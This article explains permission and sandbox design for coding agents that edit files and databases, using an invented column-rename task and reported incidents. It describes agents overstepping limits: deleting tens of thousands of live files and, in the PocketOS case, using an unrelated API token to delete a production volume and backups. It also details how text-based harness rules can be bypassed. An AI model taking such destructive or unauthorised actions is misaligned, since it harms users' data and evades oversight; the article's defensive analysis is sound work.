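# Failure handling and permission design for coding agents that modify files and databases

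## How a coding agent changes files and databases

A coding agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and queries databases with little supervision. Examples include Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. The model itself produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request to do one thing, such as run a shell command (a line of the kind a developer types into a terminal), edit a file or query a database. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, applies permission rules, runs the tool calls and returns the results. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

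The model and harness work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, and the model replies with either a final message or a tool call. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a much shorter session, in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then requests the two relevant files, submits an edit, requests another test run and reports that all three tests pass.

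Most tool calls in a coding agent's session only read data, and those that write vary in how easily a person can undo them. Claude Code copies a file before editing it so the user can restore the earlier version, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, these checkpoints do not cover databases or other remote systems. If a shell command changed a file, rewinding restores it only if Claude had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation.

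### The running task

The example used throughout is invented. An online shop keeps its orders in a two-million-row table called `orders` in PostgreSQL, an open-source database server. The table's `cust_ref` column holds each order's customer number. A developer asks a coding agent to rename the column to `customer_id` and update the code that uses it.

The code is in one project folder. `orders.py` describes the table to the shop's application, `monthly.sql` contains a sales report that mentions the column by name, a `migrations` folder holds the scripts that change the database's structure, and another folder holds the tests. The shop has a test database on the developer's machine, with a few thousand made-up orders, and a production database that serves customers.

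Three logins give access to the test and production databases. The test login can do anything in the test database. The application's production login can read and change rows but cannot alter the table's structure. The migration login owns the production table, so in PostgreSQL it can rename or drop columns. Both production passwords are stored in a settings file on the developer's machine.

Renaming the `cust_ref` column takes a single statement, and PostgreSQL only changes the name in its catalogue, not the table's two million rows. Any program that still uses the old name then fails immediately. Teams that cannot accept the interruption often add a second column, copy the values across in batches and drop the old column later. The size of the table then matters, because the copying takes time and can stop partway.

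### One write, step by step

Suppose the agent has reached the point of renaming the column in the test database. The model has in its prompt a list of the available tools, the user's request and, in Codex, a message describing which folders it may write to and when it must ask for permission. It produces a structured piece of text that names the shell tool and gives the command:

`psql "$TEST_DATABASE_URL" -c "ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN cust_ref TO customer_id"`

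`psql` is PostgreSQL's command-line program, and `$TEST_DATABASE_URL` stands for the address and password of the test database. Nothing has changed yet. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) stresses that a model can propose a tool call but cannot execute one.

The harness then checks the proposed call. Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are user-supplied scripts that can refuse the call. It then applies permission rules. According to Anthropic, it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A rule that denies all commands for a cloud service therefore overrides a narrower rule that allows one of them. If no rule decides, the harness's permission mode determines which actions run immediately, which need approval and which are refused. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most writes. In auto mode, the default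 starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a second model reviews actions instead. If the check itself breaks, the harness must either refuse the action or let it through. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

If the call passes, the harness starts `psql` as a process, and the operating system decides what that process may access. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a container, further restricts what the process can read, write or reach over the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, locally run Codex by default has no network access and can write only in the current workspace, so a command aimed at a remote database can fail before reaching it. If `psql` does connect, the database server checks the login and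 whether that login owns the table, then either makes the change or returns an error with a code. The server has no access to the prompt or the harness's rules, and it receives the same login and statement as it would if the developer had typed the command by hand.

In the last step, the harness reports the result to the model by adding the command's output and exit code to the prompt. A process on a Unix-like system writes its results to standard output and its warnings and errors to standard error. When it ends, it also returns an exit code, which by convention is zero for success and nonzero for failure. After a successful rename, `psql` prints `ALTER TABLE`, and the model has little other evidence that the rename worked.

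The agent can edit `orders.py` more directly with the harness's own editing tool. Claude Code's tool replaces one exact string with another. Anthropic lists three conditions: Claude has normally read the file first (newer models may skip this in some cases), the old text must match exactly, and it must occur only once unless the call asks to replace every occurrence. If `cust_ref` appears eleven times in the file, a call to replace just one occurrence using only that name as the old text fails with an explanation instead of changing the wrong line. Shell commands that rewrite a file have no comparable check.

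### What the report leaves out

The model's only information about the machine is what its tools return, and these results are often ambiguous. The search program `grep` ends with exit code 1 when it finds no match, which is a valid result when checking whether any file still mentions `cust_ref`. Claude Code treats 1 as a valid result for `grep`, `diff` and a handful of other commands, but as a failure for everything else, including programs such as `cmp` for which 1 only means that two files differ. Mistaking a failure for a success is worse. When `psql` runs a file of statements, it continues by default after one fails and still ends with exit code 0, so a migration can look successful when its most important statement did nothing. The model can still find the error message in standard error.

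Some of a command's output may also be missing. OpenAI's platform cuts long output to a limit that the model sets for each command, so that it doesn't fill the prompt. The platform keeps the beginning and end and marks the gap, so an error in the middle of a long migration log could be cut. Claude Code reads back up to 30,000 characters by default. On Linux, Claude Code users can cap the memory available to commands. If commands exceed the cap, the system kills one of them, and the result shows that the command died but doesn't mention the cap.

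An agent can also mistake a command that reached its time limit for one that has stopped. Claude Code gives a foreground command two minutes by default and ten at most, then usually moves it to the background, where it keeps running, and reports the move. Even if a harness stops `psql`, the database server can continue executing a statement it has already received. An agent copying two million values might make this mistake and start a second copy while the first is still running.

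A command's text can be a poor guide to its effects. `make test` runs whatever the project's build file lists under that name, which may include emptying a database. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, can run scripts stored in a project's own folder, so Claude Code in Manual mode prompts before a command that moves to another folder and runs Git there. A command's effects also depend on the shell it runs in. Suppose the model sets the variable `DATABASE_URL` to the test database in one command and runs `python migrate.py` in the next. With Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a component for developers who build their own agents, the application keeps one shell open between calls, so the variable survives and the script changes the test database. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, so the variable is lost. If the script then falls back on its settings file, it may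 connect to production. A reviewer who looked only at the second command would see nothing wrong with it.

### Instructions, rules and restrictions

A developer can try to keep an agent away from the production database in three ways. An instruction in the prompt influences what the model attempts. A harness rule is a check that the program around the model applies to a proposed call before running it. An enforced restriction is a limit that the operating system, a container or the database server applies to a process or a login, however the command is worded.

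The developer could write "work only on the test database" in the project's instruction file. That may well work most of the time, but Anthropic says in its documentation that such text does not change what the harness permits, and that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". The developer could add a rule refusing any command that contains the production server's name, but that would not stop `python migrate.py`, because the name never appears in the command. Anthropic acknowledges that shell rules can miss commands in this way. It gives the example of a rule against commands beginning `git push`, which misses `git -C . push`, and says its shell rules are not a security boundary around a program. Rules about files have the same gap. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that the built-in file tools and the shell can both reach the same files,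 and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. A rule against reading the settings file applies to the file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself.

An enforced restriction closes that gap. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces the sandbox boundary on every shell command and its child processes, which include the Python script. But Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, Bolin notes, and leaves tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, an open standard for linking agents to outside services) to enforce their own limits. If the agent sends its queries through an MCP database server, they are limited only by that server's restrictions and the database login's permissions.

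*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, gives the general argument for relying mainly on enforcement. A well-behaved model can still carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents that, and an attacker who takes over a model gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action. This seems right, though enforcement can also fail. Rashidi confirmed several flaws against the US government's vulnerability database, including two that have since been patched. Claude Code before version 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it, and a bug in `runc`, which many containers depend on, let a crafted container reach the host's files.

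The same reasoning leads to the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its task requires. An agent on a developer's own machine starts with much more than that. Claude Code, for example, can run any command that the user could. For the first part of the running task, the agent needs to write to the project folder and use the test login. It doesn't need either production login, and the simplest protection is to keep both out of its reach. Codex's cloud version does something similar by making secrets available during set-up and removing them before the agent starts work. Xu and colleagues describe how OpenAI's hosted containers use a proxy to insert the real secret into requests to approved destinations, so that the model and the container receive only placeholders. The agent can still use whatever access the hidden secret gives.

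The drawback of least privilege is that an agent without production access cannot finish the rename or check that the production table matches the test one. A person has to run the last statement or grant the agent access when it is needed.

### Three questions about every write

After each write that an agent attempts, it needs to be established whether the action was allowed, whether it happened, and what the agent should do next. Whether the developer authorised a change depends on the request and any limits that came with it. A successful result shows only that no control stopped the action, not that the developer authorised it. Checking the file or database settles whether the change happened, while an error message is evidence but often not proof. The next step depends on both answers, and on what another attempt would do if the first one had gone through.

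Suppose the agent in the running task confuses these. The developer, in a hurry, has given it the migration login for production. The agent sends the command to rename `cust_ref` to `customer_id`, and the server carries it out, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The model sees an error saying that the server closed the connection unexpectedly and assumes the rename didn't happen. The agent tries again, and the server returns an error saying that `cust_ref` does not exist. The agent assumes the missing column is the problem and adds a new, empty `cust_ref`. The next attempt fails because `customer_id` already exists. The agent mistakes that column, which holds the original data, for a leftover and drops it, then renames the empty column without an error.

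The table now has the column name the developer asked for, but the customer numbers of two million orders are gone. The login permitted all of those statements, but the developer had asked only for a rename. One query listing the table's columns after the connection dropped would have shown that the work was already complete.

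## Limiting which files the agent can change

Most of the rename task is file editing, so the developer must decide which files the agent may write to. The usual choices are to let the agent only read files, write anywhere in the project folder, write only to a list of named paths, or write anywhere the developer can.

### Four levels of write access

Read-only access suits code review, planning and questions about the code. An agent with read-only access can find every mention of `cust_ref` and propose a migration, which a person then applies. Read-only access doesn't prevent disclosure, because whatever the agent reads goes into the prompt and so to the company running the model. If the agent can read the settings file, both production passwords can reach that company.

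Write access to the project suits ordinary development, because an agent that can edit the code and run the tests can find some of its own mistakes. But this access puts the whole folder at risk, including uncommitted work and files that Git ignores, as well as any system that later runs the code. For example, if the agent adds a harmful line to `orders.py` and the developer deploys it, the shop's application will run that line with the production login.

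A list of allowed paths can be narrower than the project folder, covering only `migrations` and the tests, or it can add files from outside, such as a shared library. This works well when the developer knows beforehand which files the task involves. If the agent finds that a report in an unlisted folder also uses `cust_ref`, it has to stop and ask. Developers may also list more than the task needs. Listing the whole home directory to make one configuration file writable also lets the agent change the shell profile and every other project there.

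Unrestricted access is reasonable on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it. On a laptop, it exposes other projects, access keys and any connected backup drive.

### Codex and Claude Code compared

Codex sets file access levels through its sandbox, while Claude Code has separate settings for the permission mode and the sandbox. The table is based on OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 and Anthropic's from November 2026, which covers Claude Code up to version 2.1.311.

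| Level | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | `read-only` sandbox | Plan mode, or `dontAsk` mode with no rules allowing writes |
| Write in the project | `workspace-write`: the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp` | `acceptEdits` and auto modes: file edits in the working directory |
| Listed paths | Additional writable folders | Additional working directories |
| Unrestricted | `danger-full-access` | `bypassPermissions` mode with the sandbox off |

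The rows are only rough equivalents. Codex in `read-only` can still ask the user to approve an edit, unless the user also sets approvals to `never`. Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but lets the model run shell commands to explore, subject to review. If the user has made bypassing permissions available in an interactive terminal session, Anthropic says Claude Code no longer enforces those blocks. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts goes through. `dontAsk` is stricter because it refuses any call that would otherwise need a prompt.

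In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code also automatically approves several shell commands inside the working directory, including `rm`, `mv` and `sed`, so the agent can delete files there without asking the user.

OpenAI recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control and `read-only` for others, which makes sense because Git can undo a bad edit to a committed file. Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments such as containers. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in that mode as root unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox.

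By default, Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside, and an existing allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. Strict sandbox mode turns these retries off, so a developer who relies on the sandbox to protect files should enable it.

### How the operating system enforces a limit

Every program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open, change or delete a file, and enforced limits apply at that point.

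The oldest such limit is file permissions. On Linux and macOS, each file has an owner and a record of who may read, write or run it, which the kernel checks against the account running the process. File permissions do little when the agent runs under the developer's own account, because a file's owner can change its permissions back. Marking `orders.py` read-only doesn't prevent its deletion either, since deleting a file requires write permission on the folder that contains it. File permissions become useful when the agent has a separate account that owns only the files it may change.

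A read-only mount is harder to undo. Mounting attaches a set of files at some point in the folder tree, and the kernel refuses all writes through a mount marked read-only, whatever the permissions of the individual files. On Linux, the program `bwrap` (short for bubblewrap) can give a process its own arrangement of mounts. If the shop's code is in `~/shop`, a simplified command would be:

`bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind ~/shop ~/shop --ro-bind ~/shop/.git ~/shop/.git --dev /dev bash`

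This `bwrap` command makes the whole disk read-only, then the project writable, then the project's Git data read-only again. These restrictions apply to the shell it starts and everything launched from that shell. Codex has used `bwrap` on Linux since version 0.115, together with seccomp.

Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a process makes to the kernel. It can block whole kinds of request, such as opening a network connection or mounting a disk. It cannot restrict writes to a particular folder, because the filter receives the path's memory address and cannot read the path itself. Landlock, another Linux feature, can enforce that restriction. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations allowed in each, and can later add restrictions but not remove them. Landlock needs no administrator rights, but its coverage depends on the kernel version. Before Linux 6.2,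 it could not stop a program from emptying an existing file.

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. Codex starts each command through `sandbox-exec` with a profile that lists the permitted operations, and the kernel checks the command against the profile while the command runs.

A container gives its processes a separate file tree, containing only the files in its image and any host folders mounted into it. If the developer mounts only the project, the agent can't read or change the laptop's other files. Codex's own sandbox may not work inside a container that blocks the kernel features it needs. In that case, OpenAI advises relying on the container for isolation and running Codex with full access inside it. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

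Child processes inherit all these limits, but programs already running outside the sandbox do not. For example, Docker, a common program for running containers, has a background service that often runs with administrator rights. If the agent can send requests to this service, the agent can request a new container with the laptop's entire disk mounted inside. A file policy therefore also has to cover the local services the agent can contact.

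### Matching the text of a command

Harness rules that look for dangerous commands have to predict a command's effect from its text. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation after Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which names three project folders and then the user's entire home directory.

Claude Code now checks `rm` and `rmdir` commands for what Anthropic calls critical paths, which include the root of the disk, the home directory and the working directory. No allow rule can approve a removal that the check recognises. The check looks inside nested commands and scripts passed to `bash -c`. It also flags `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, because the command targets everything on the disk if `DIR` is empty. Writing `"${DIR:?}"/*` instead makes the shell stop with an error when the variable is empty.

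This check would probably have caught the Mac command, but it covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so, like other shell rules, it misses deletions made by a script. Variables are also a problem, because a command that uses one can look the same whether its target is a scratch folder or a home directory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a variable collision, in which one name ends up serving two purposes, preceded that loss.

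A sandbox that allowed writes only in the project would have limited the damage from the Mac command. `rm` would have failed on every file outside the project, but it would still have deleted the project itself if that was stored in the home directory. The user would then have needed a copy elsewhere to recover it.

### Why a path does not identify a file

The operating system uses a path to find a file, and several paths can lead to the same file. In the simplest cases, the same location is just written in different ways. `migrations/../orders.py` refers to `orders.py`, because `..` means the folder above. On Windows, `C:\`, `\\?\C:\` and `\\localhost\C$` all refer to the same drive, but Claude Code's deletion check has recognised the last two only since version 2.1.292.

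Links are harder to handle. A symbolic link is a small file that sends any program opening it to another path. If `migrations/old` is a symbolic link to the home directory, then `migrations/old/.bashrc` looks like a project file but is the developer's shell profile. A Windows junction does the same for folders but is stored differently on disk. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and neither name reveals the other. Some package managers use hard links to share library files between projects, so editing a library file in one project can change it in another.

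*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes fixed rules that sit above the harness, including a check on where certain agents may write. The published pseudocode removes `.` and `..` from the path, rejects any `..` that remains, and tests whether the result begins with an allowed folder. This catches paths that use `..` to leave an allowed folder, but it does not look up links on the disk, so it would accept `migrations/old/.bashrc` in the example above.

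Claude Code resolves symbolic links before approving an edit automatically, and does not auto-approve a write that would end up outside the allowed folders. After the check but before the write, however, another process could replace a folder with a link. The kernel avoids this gap because it applies its limits to the file it actually reaches. Hard links can still defeat limits based on folders, because the same file can have one name inside the project and another outside it.

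### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post was gone by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the claim on 25 September.

According to the developer's account, as retold in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent had eleven repairs to make to software for analysing historical stock-options data. It was told to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh required rebuilding a test copy of the environment, and the agent began by clearing out the old one.

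The old copy contained 614 junctions that led back to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent wrote its own Python cleanup script and intended it not to follow symbolic links. The script didn't treat the junctions as links, so it followed them and deleted the files they led to. It removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. The agent then noticed the damage and told the developer.

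Git could not restore the files because the script had also deleted the folders where the local repository stored file contents and history. Only an index listing 7,221 paths survived. The live project lost far more files than that, and although some of them were Git's own, even an intact repository might not have restored everything.

All of this is the developer's account. TechRadar cites no examination of the computer and no comment from Anthropic. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives TechRadar as its source, so it isn't independent confirmation. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* also presents the deletion as an allegation. The explanation is at least technically plausible, because Python's usual test for a symbolic link, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction, and Python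 added a separate test for junctions only in version 3.12.

If the account is accurate, the developer's instructions were clear and the agent was trying to follow them. A rule against dangerous `rm` commands would not have applied to a Python script. Limiting writes to the project folder might not have helped either, if the live files were in the same project. Making only the test copy writable would have protected the live files, because Windows checks access to the file that a junction leads to. Keeping the Git folder read-only would have saved the history, and a copy on another machine would have survived whatever the script did.

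### Files that change what runs later

Some files need more protection than ordinary code because other programs act on them automatically, often outside the sandbox. A shell profile such as `.bashrc` runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. Git runs scripts called hooks at set points, such as before a commit. The agent's own settings determine what it may do in its next session. An agent confined to the project could add a line to any of these files and have it run later with the developer's full rights. Even a well-meant fix to a slow hook would run with those rights.

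*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform on which scientists use coding agents to build and run computations on shared machines. Agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but they need the user's approval to write elsewhere in the home directory. Thareja and colleagues explain that a write without approval to a shell profile or the agent's configuration could change the agent's permissions.

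Studio applies this policy through each agent's built-in permission system. Every process runs under the user's own account, so the operating system would not stop an approved script from changing the profile. The version for computing clusters also gives Studio its own home directory so that it never writes to the user's real one. The evidence for the design comes from case studies that Thareja and colleagues describe as observational. These studies don't measure how many harmful writes the policy prevents.

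Madatha's design assigns each agent one of five tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | File access | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readonly` | Exploration and review | Read | No |
| `scribe` | Documentation and scanning | Write within declared paths | No |
| `operations` | Git, testing services and deployment | Read and write | Yes |
| `specialist` | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| `orchestrator` | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

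If an agent's definition asks for a tool that its tier forbids, installation fails. The path check applies only to `scribe`. This is sensible, because an agent with a shell could write elsewhere anyway, but it leaves agents that need to run tests without a path limit. To restrict those agents, Madatha adds a list of forbidden text patterns that applies to every tier. The patterns cover direct access to `.git/config`, redirecting Git's hooks to another folder, and writing to places from which the system starts programs automatically. Because they match text, they can miss the same things as other command rules.

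In Madatha's tests, the software rejected all 15 definitions that asked for too much access and all 20 forbidden strings. Madatha notes that these inputs were constructed to be caught, so the results don't show how well the design works in practice. A survey in the same paper found that fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories declared any permissions, which suggests that few projects write down such limits. Madatha calls this figure indicative because the search method was fragile and found only 31 genuine cases.

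Codex and Claude Code both protect certain files inside an otherwise writable project. Codex makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only, along with everything inside them. If `.git` is a file pointing to Git data stored elsewhere, Codex protects that location too. Because `git commit` writes to `.git`, it fails inside the sandbox.

Claude Code's much longer list includes shell profiles, editor settings, package-manager configuration, and the folders and files of popular hook tools such as Husky, which keeps its scripts outside `.git`. Allow rules in a settings file cannot approve writes to these paths in advance, although `bypassPermissions` mode permits those writes. Codex's shorter list matters less for shell profiles, because `workspace-write` doesn't normally allow writes to the home directory. It matters more for projects that use Husky, because Codex would treat Husky's hooks as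 ordinary files.

A list of files the agent can't change will never cover every file that runs later, because the agent has to edit some of them. For example, it has to edit the tests, which run on the developer's machine, and `orders.py`, which runs in production. To protect against harmful changes to those files, a person has to read the changes before running the code outside the sandbox.

### A file policy for the column rename

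For the running task, the developer should make a fresh clone of the repository and mount it in a container as the only folder from the laptop. The clone contains only committed files, so it leaves out any settings file that Git ignores. The developer then adds a new settings file with only the test login. If anyone ever committed the production passwords, the clone's history still contains them, so the developer should change them first.

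| Files | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `orders.py`, `monthly.sql`, the tests and other source code | Write | Any of them may use `cust_ref` |
| `migrations` | Write | The task needs one new script |
| `.git`, hook scripts, agent and editor settings | Read-only | Other programs act on them outside the container |
| The new settings file | Read-only | The agent needs the test login but has no reason to change it |
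| The original project, production passwords and home directory | None | The task doesn't need them |

This gives the agent write access to the project, with a few exceptions. Listing individual source files would be stricter, but the agent can't know which files mention `cust_ref` until it has searched, and a mistake in the clone would do little harm. The operating system should enforce the read-only rows through mounts, because the agent needs a shell to run the tests. Before starting, the developer should list any links in the clone and check where they lead.

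When the agent finishes, the developer reviews the changes and makes the commit. The developer should run `git status` as well as `git diff`, because `git diff` omits untracked files such as the new migration script. An edit to an existing file in `migrations` is a warning sign, because production has already run those scripts and changing one would leave a false record of how the database reached its present structure.

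## Giving the agent access to a database

The file policy for the rename does not protect the rows in `orders`. When the agent runs `psql`, the program sends SQL to the database server, which changes its own files outside the sandbox, often on another machine. Blocking the network would prevent this, but the agent needs a database connection to test its migration, and the sandbox doesn't restrict the SQL sent over that connection.

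The credential an agent uses determines what it can do to a database. The database server checks a login to decide which SQL statements the agent may run. If a hosting company runs the server, the company also accepts requests to create and delete whole servers and disks, and it checks these against an API token, a long password meant for programs. Neither system enforces the other's rules, so an agent whose login can't drop a single table can still delete the disk that holds the database if it finds the hosting company's token.

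### Roles, grants and ownership

The agent should have its own role, which is PostgreSQL's term for a login, instead of using the application's. The developer can then restrict or remove that role without affecting the shop.

A new role can usually connect to the database, but it cannot read a table until someone grants it access. Each grant names a table and an operation: `SELECT` to read rows, `INSERT` to add them, `UPDATE` to change them, `DELETE` to remove them and `TRUNCATE` to remove all rows at once. The developer can limit `SELECT`, `INSERT` and `UPDATE` to particular columns.

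PostgreSQL has no grant for changing a table's structure. Only the table's owner, a member of the owning role or a superuser (an administrator exempt from permission checks) can rename a column, and all of them can also drop the table. The developer therefore cannot give the agent permission only to rename `cust_ref` in production. Lending the agent the application's production login wouldn't allow the rename, and would let an `UPDATE` without a condition overwrite two million customer numbers.

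A role with only `SELECT` grants may still be able to change data. PostgreSQL functions marked `SECURITY DEFINER` run with their owner's rights, and by default every role may call a new function. If the shop has such a function for cancelling orders, a "read-only" agent could call it. PostgreSQL can also make a role's transactions read-only by default, but the role can turn this setting off for its own session, so the developer should rely on grants.

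The test login should own the test database and its tables, but it should not be a superuser. Developers often make it one to give it full control of the test database. A PostgreSQL superuser can run shell commands on the server's machine with `COPY ... PROGRAM`. In the running example, that machine is the developer's laptop, so the agent could use the test database to get out of its container.

### Rows, locks and time limits

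Row-level security restricts a role to certain rows. The table's owner turns it on and writes policies, which set the conditions a row must meet before a given role can use it. An agent investigating one customer's complaint could then read only that customer's orders. The developer should try this on a copy first, because once row-level security is on, a role without a policy can't read any rows, and PostgreSQL reports no error. If the developer forgot to write a policy for the application's login, the table would look empty to the shop. The table's owner is exempt by default, and policies do not apply to `TRUNCATE`. The rename doesn't need row-level security, because it affects the column in every row.

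Locks matter more for the rename, because PostgreSQL takes a lock that blocks all other use of the table, including reading. The rename needs this lock for only a moment, but it first has to wait for running queries to finish. If the report `monthly.sql` has been reading `orders` for five minutes, the rename waits for it to finish, and every new query from the shop waits behind the rename. Setting `lock_timeout` to three seconds makes the rename fail after waiting that long, so the shop's queries can continue.

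A second setting, `statement_timeout`, limits how long a statement may run. The server enforces this limit, so it still ends a long copy after the harness has lost track of the command. Both limits are off by default. The developer can set them for a role, but an agent using that role can change them within a session, so they protect against accidents but not against an agent that deliberately overrides them.

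### A disposable copy and a reviewed pipeline

A developer can use a test database of a few thousand made-up orders to check that the new code works with the new column name, but not to find out how long copying two million values takes or whether some old orders have malformed customer numbers. For that, the developer can restore a recent backup to a separate server, give the agent full control of the copy, and delete the copy afterwards. Some hosting companies offer branches, which are copies that are faster to create because they share unchanged data with the original.

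A realistic copy contains real customer data, so the developer should replace names and addresses before the agent reads it. A copy made from the server's disk files also includes the server's roles and their passwords, so any password the agent finds on the copy also works in production. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes how restoring to a chosen moment creates a new database service next to the original, which keeps running. The new service would make a good rehearsal copy, but an agent with a hosting token that covers both services could delete either one.

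The production change itself should go through a deployment pipeline, a service that runs scripts after a person has approved them. The agent writes this script in `migrations`:

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '3s';
ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN cust_ref TO customer_id;
```

The developer reviews the agent's migration script, and the pipeline runs it with the migration login. That login's password moves from the settings file on the laptop to the pipeline. PostgreSQL can also accept the migration login only from the pipeline's address, which makes a leftover copy of the password much less useful. But if the agent can approve its own script or edit the pipeline's configuration, it can effectively use the migration login again.

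After the change, the agent may need to check production. PostgreSQL lets any role that can connect read the catalogue of tables and columns, so a role with no grants on `orders` is enough to confirm the new name:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_check LOGIN PASSWORD '...' CONNECTION LIMIT 2;
ALTER ROLE agent_check SET statement_timeout = '30s';
```

If the team copies the values into a second column instead, the agent also has to compare the two columns, which takes one more statement:

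```sql
GRANT SELECT (id, cust_ref, customer_id) ON orders TO agent_check;
```

That gives four logins for the task:

| Login | Held by | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Test login | The agent | Own and change everything in the test database, without superuser rights |
| `agent_check` | The agent, once the pipeline has run | Read production's catalogue, and three columns of `orders` if the team copies values |
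| Application login | The shop's application | Read and change rows in production |
| Migration login | The pipeline | Change the structure of the production table |

All of this governs what happens inside PostgreSQL. In the best-known deletion of 2026, the agent didn't send PostgreSQL a single statement.

### How PocketOS lost its production database

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for rental businesses, mostly car rental companies. Its database ran on Railway, a hosting company. In April 2026, PocketOS's developers were using the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model.

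In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes before they reach customers. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is the disk Railway attaches to a service. It needed an API token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

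The agent then sent Railway one request, calling the `volumeDelete` operation with the volume's ID. The volume belonged to production. Railway deleted it and its backups without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The request contained an ID made up of letters and digits but no word such as "production" or "staging", so a person asked to approve it would have had to look up the ID to see what it referred to. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments. That explanation fits the request, but it's weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such explanations afterwards from the same record anyone else can read. The agent also said it had broken its rules, which Crane took as proof that written rules had failed,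 but the rule it quoted forbade destructive Git commands and did not mention hosting services.

The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies to collect vehicles, and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

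### Conflicting dates and reports of recovery

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane's post refers to a Friday afternoon and to a Railway announcement on 23 April, "the day before our incident". TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* shows the post with the date 25 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also give 24 April for the deletion. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April, when the story was already in the news.

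When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion, and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. The OECD summary, which is marked as AI-generated, misreports the 30 hours as the length of an outage. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data on Sunday evening, within an hour of stepping in. If so, PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

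Reports also disagree about whether all the data was recovered. The Deep Dive says a three-month gap remained. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data again. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* says Crane later confirmed the recovery. Full recovery is more likely, because the gap matches what Crane described before Railway stepped in, and The Deep Dive may have taken it from his first post.

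### What Railway and Cursor said

Railway accepted part of the blame. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the agent's request like any other request with a valid token. A volume deleted in Railway's web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the API operation the agent called skipped that delay. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and postponed the deletion of backups. The Deep Dive attributes the recovery to disaster backups, which Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite in case its own hardware fails.

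Railway knew about the missing delay before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had called `volumeDelete` on the wrong one of two volumes and lost a production database. A Railway employee replied that the operation was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The reply did not mention disaster backups. A day later, Railway's support bot told another customer in *Volume accidentally overwritten* (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026) that Railway had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves. Customers evidently could not count on the disaster backups that rescued PocketOS.

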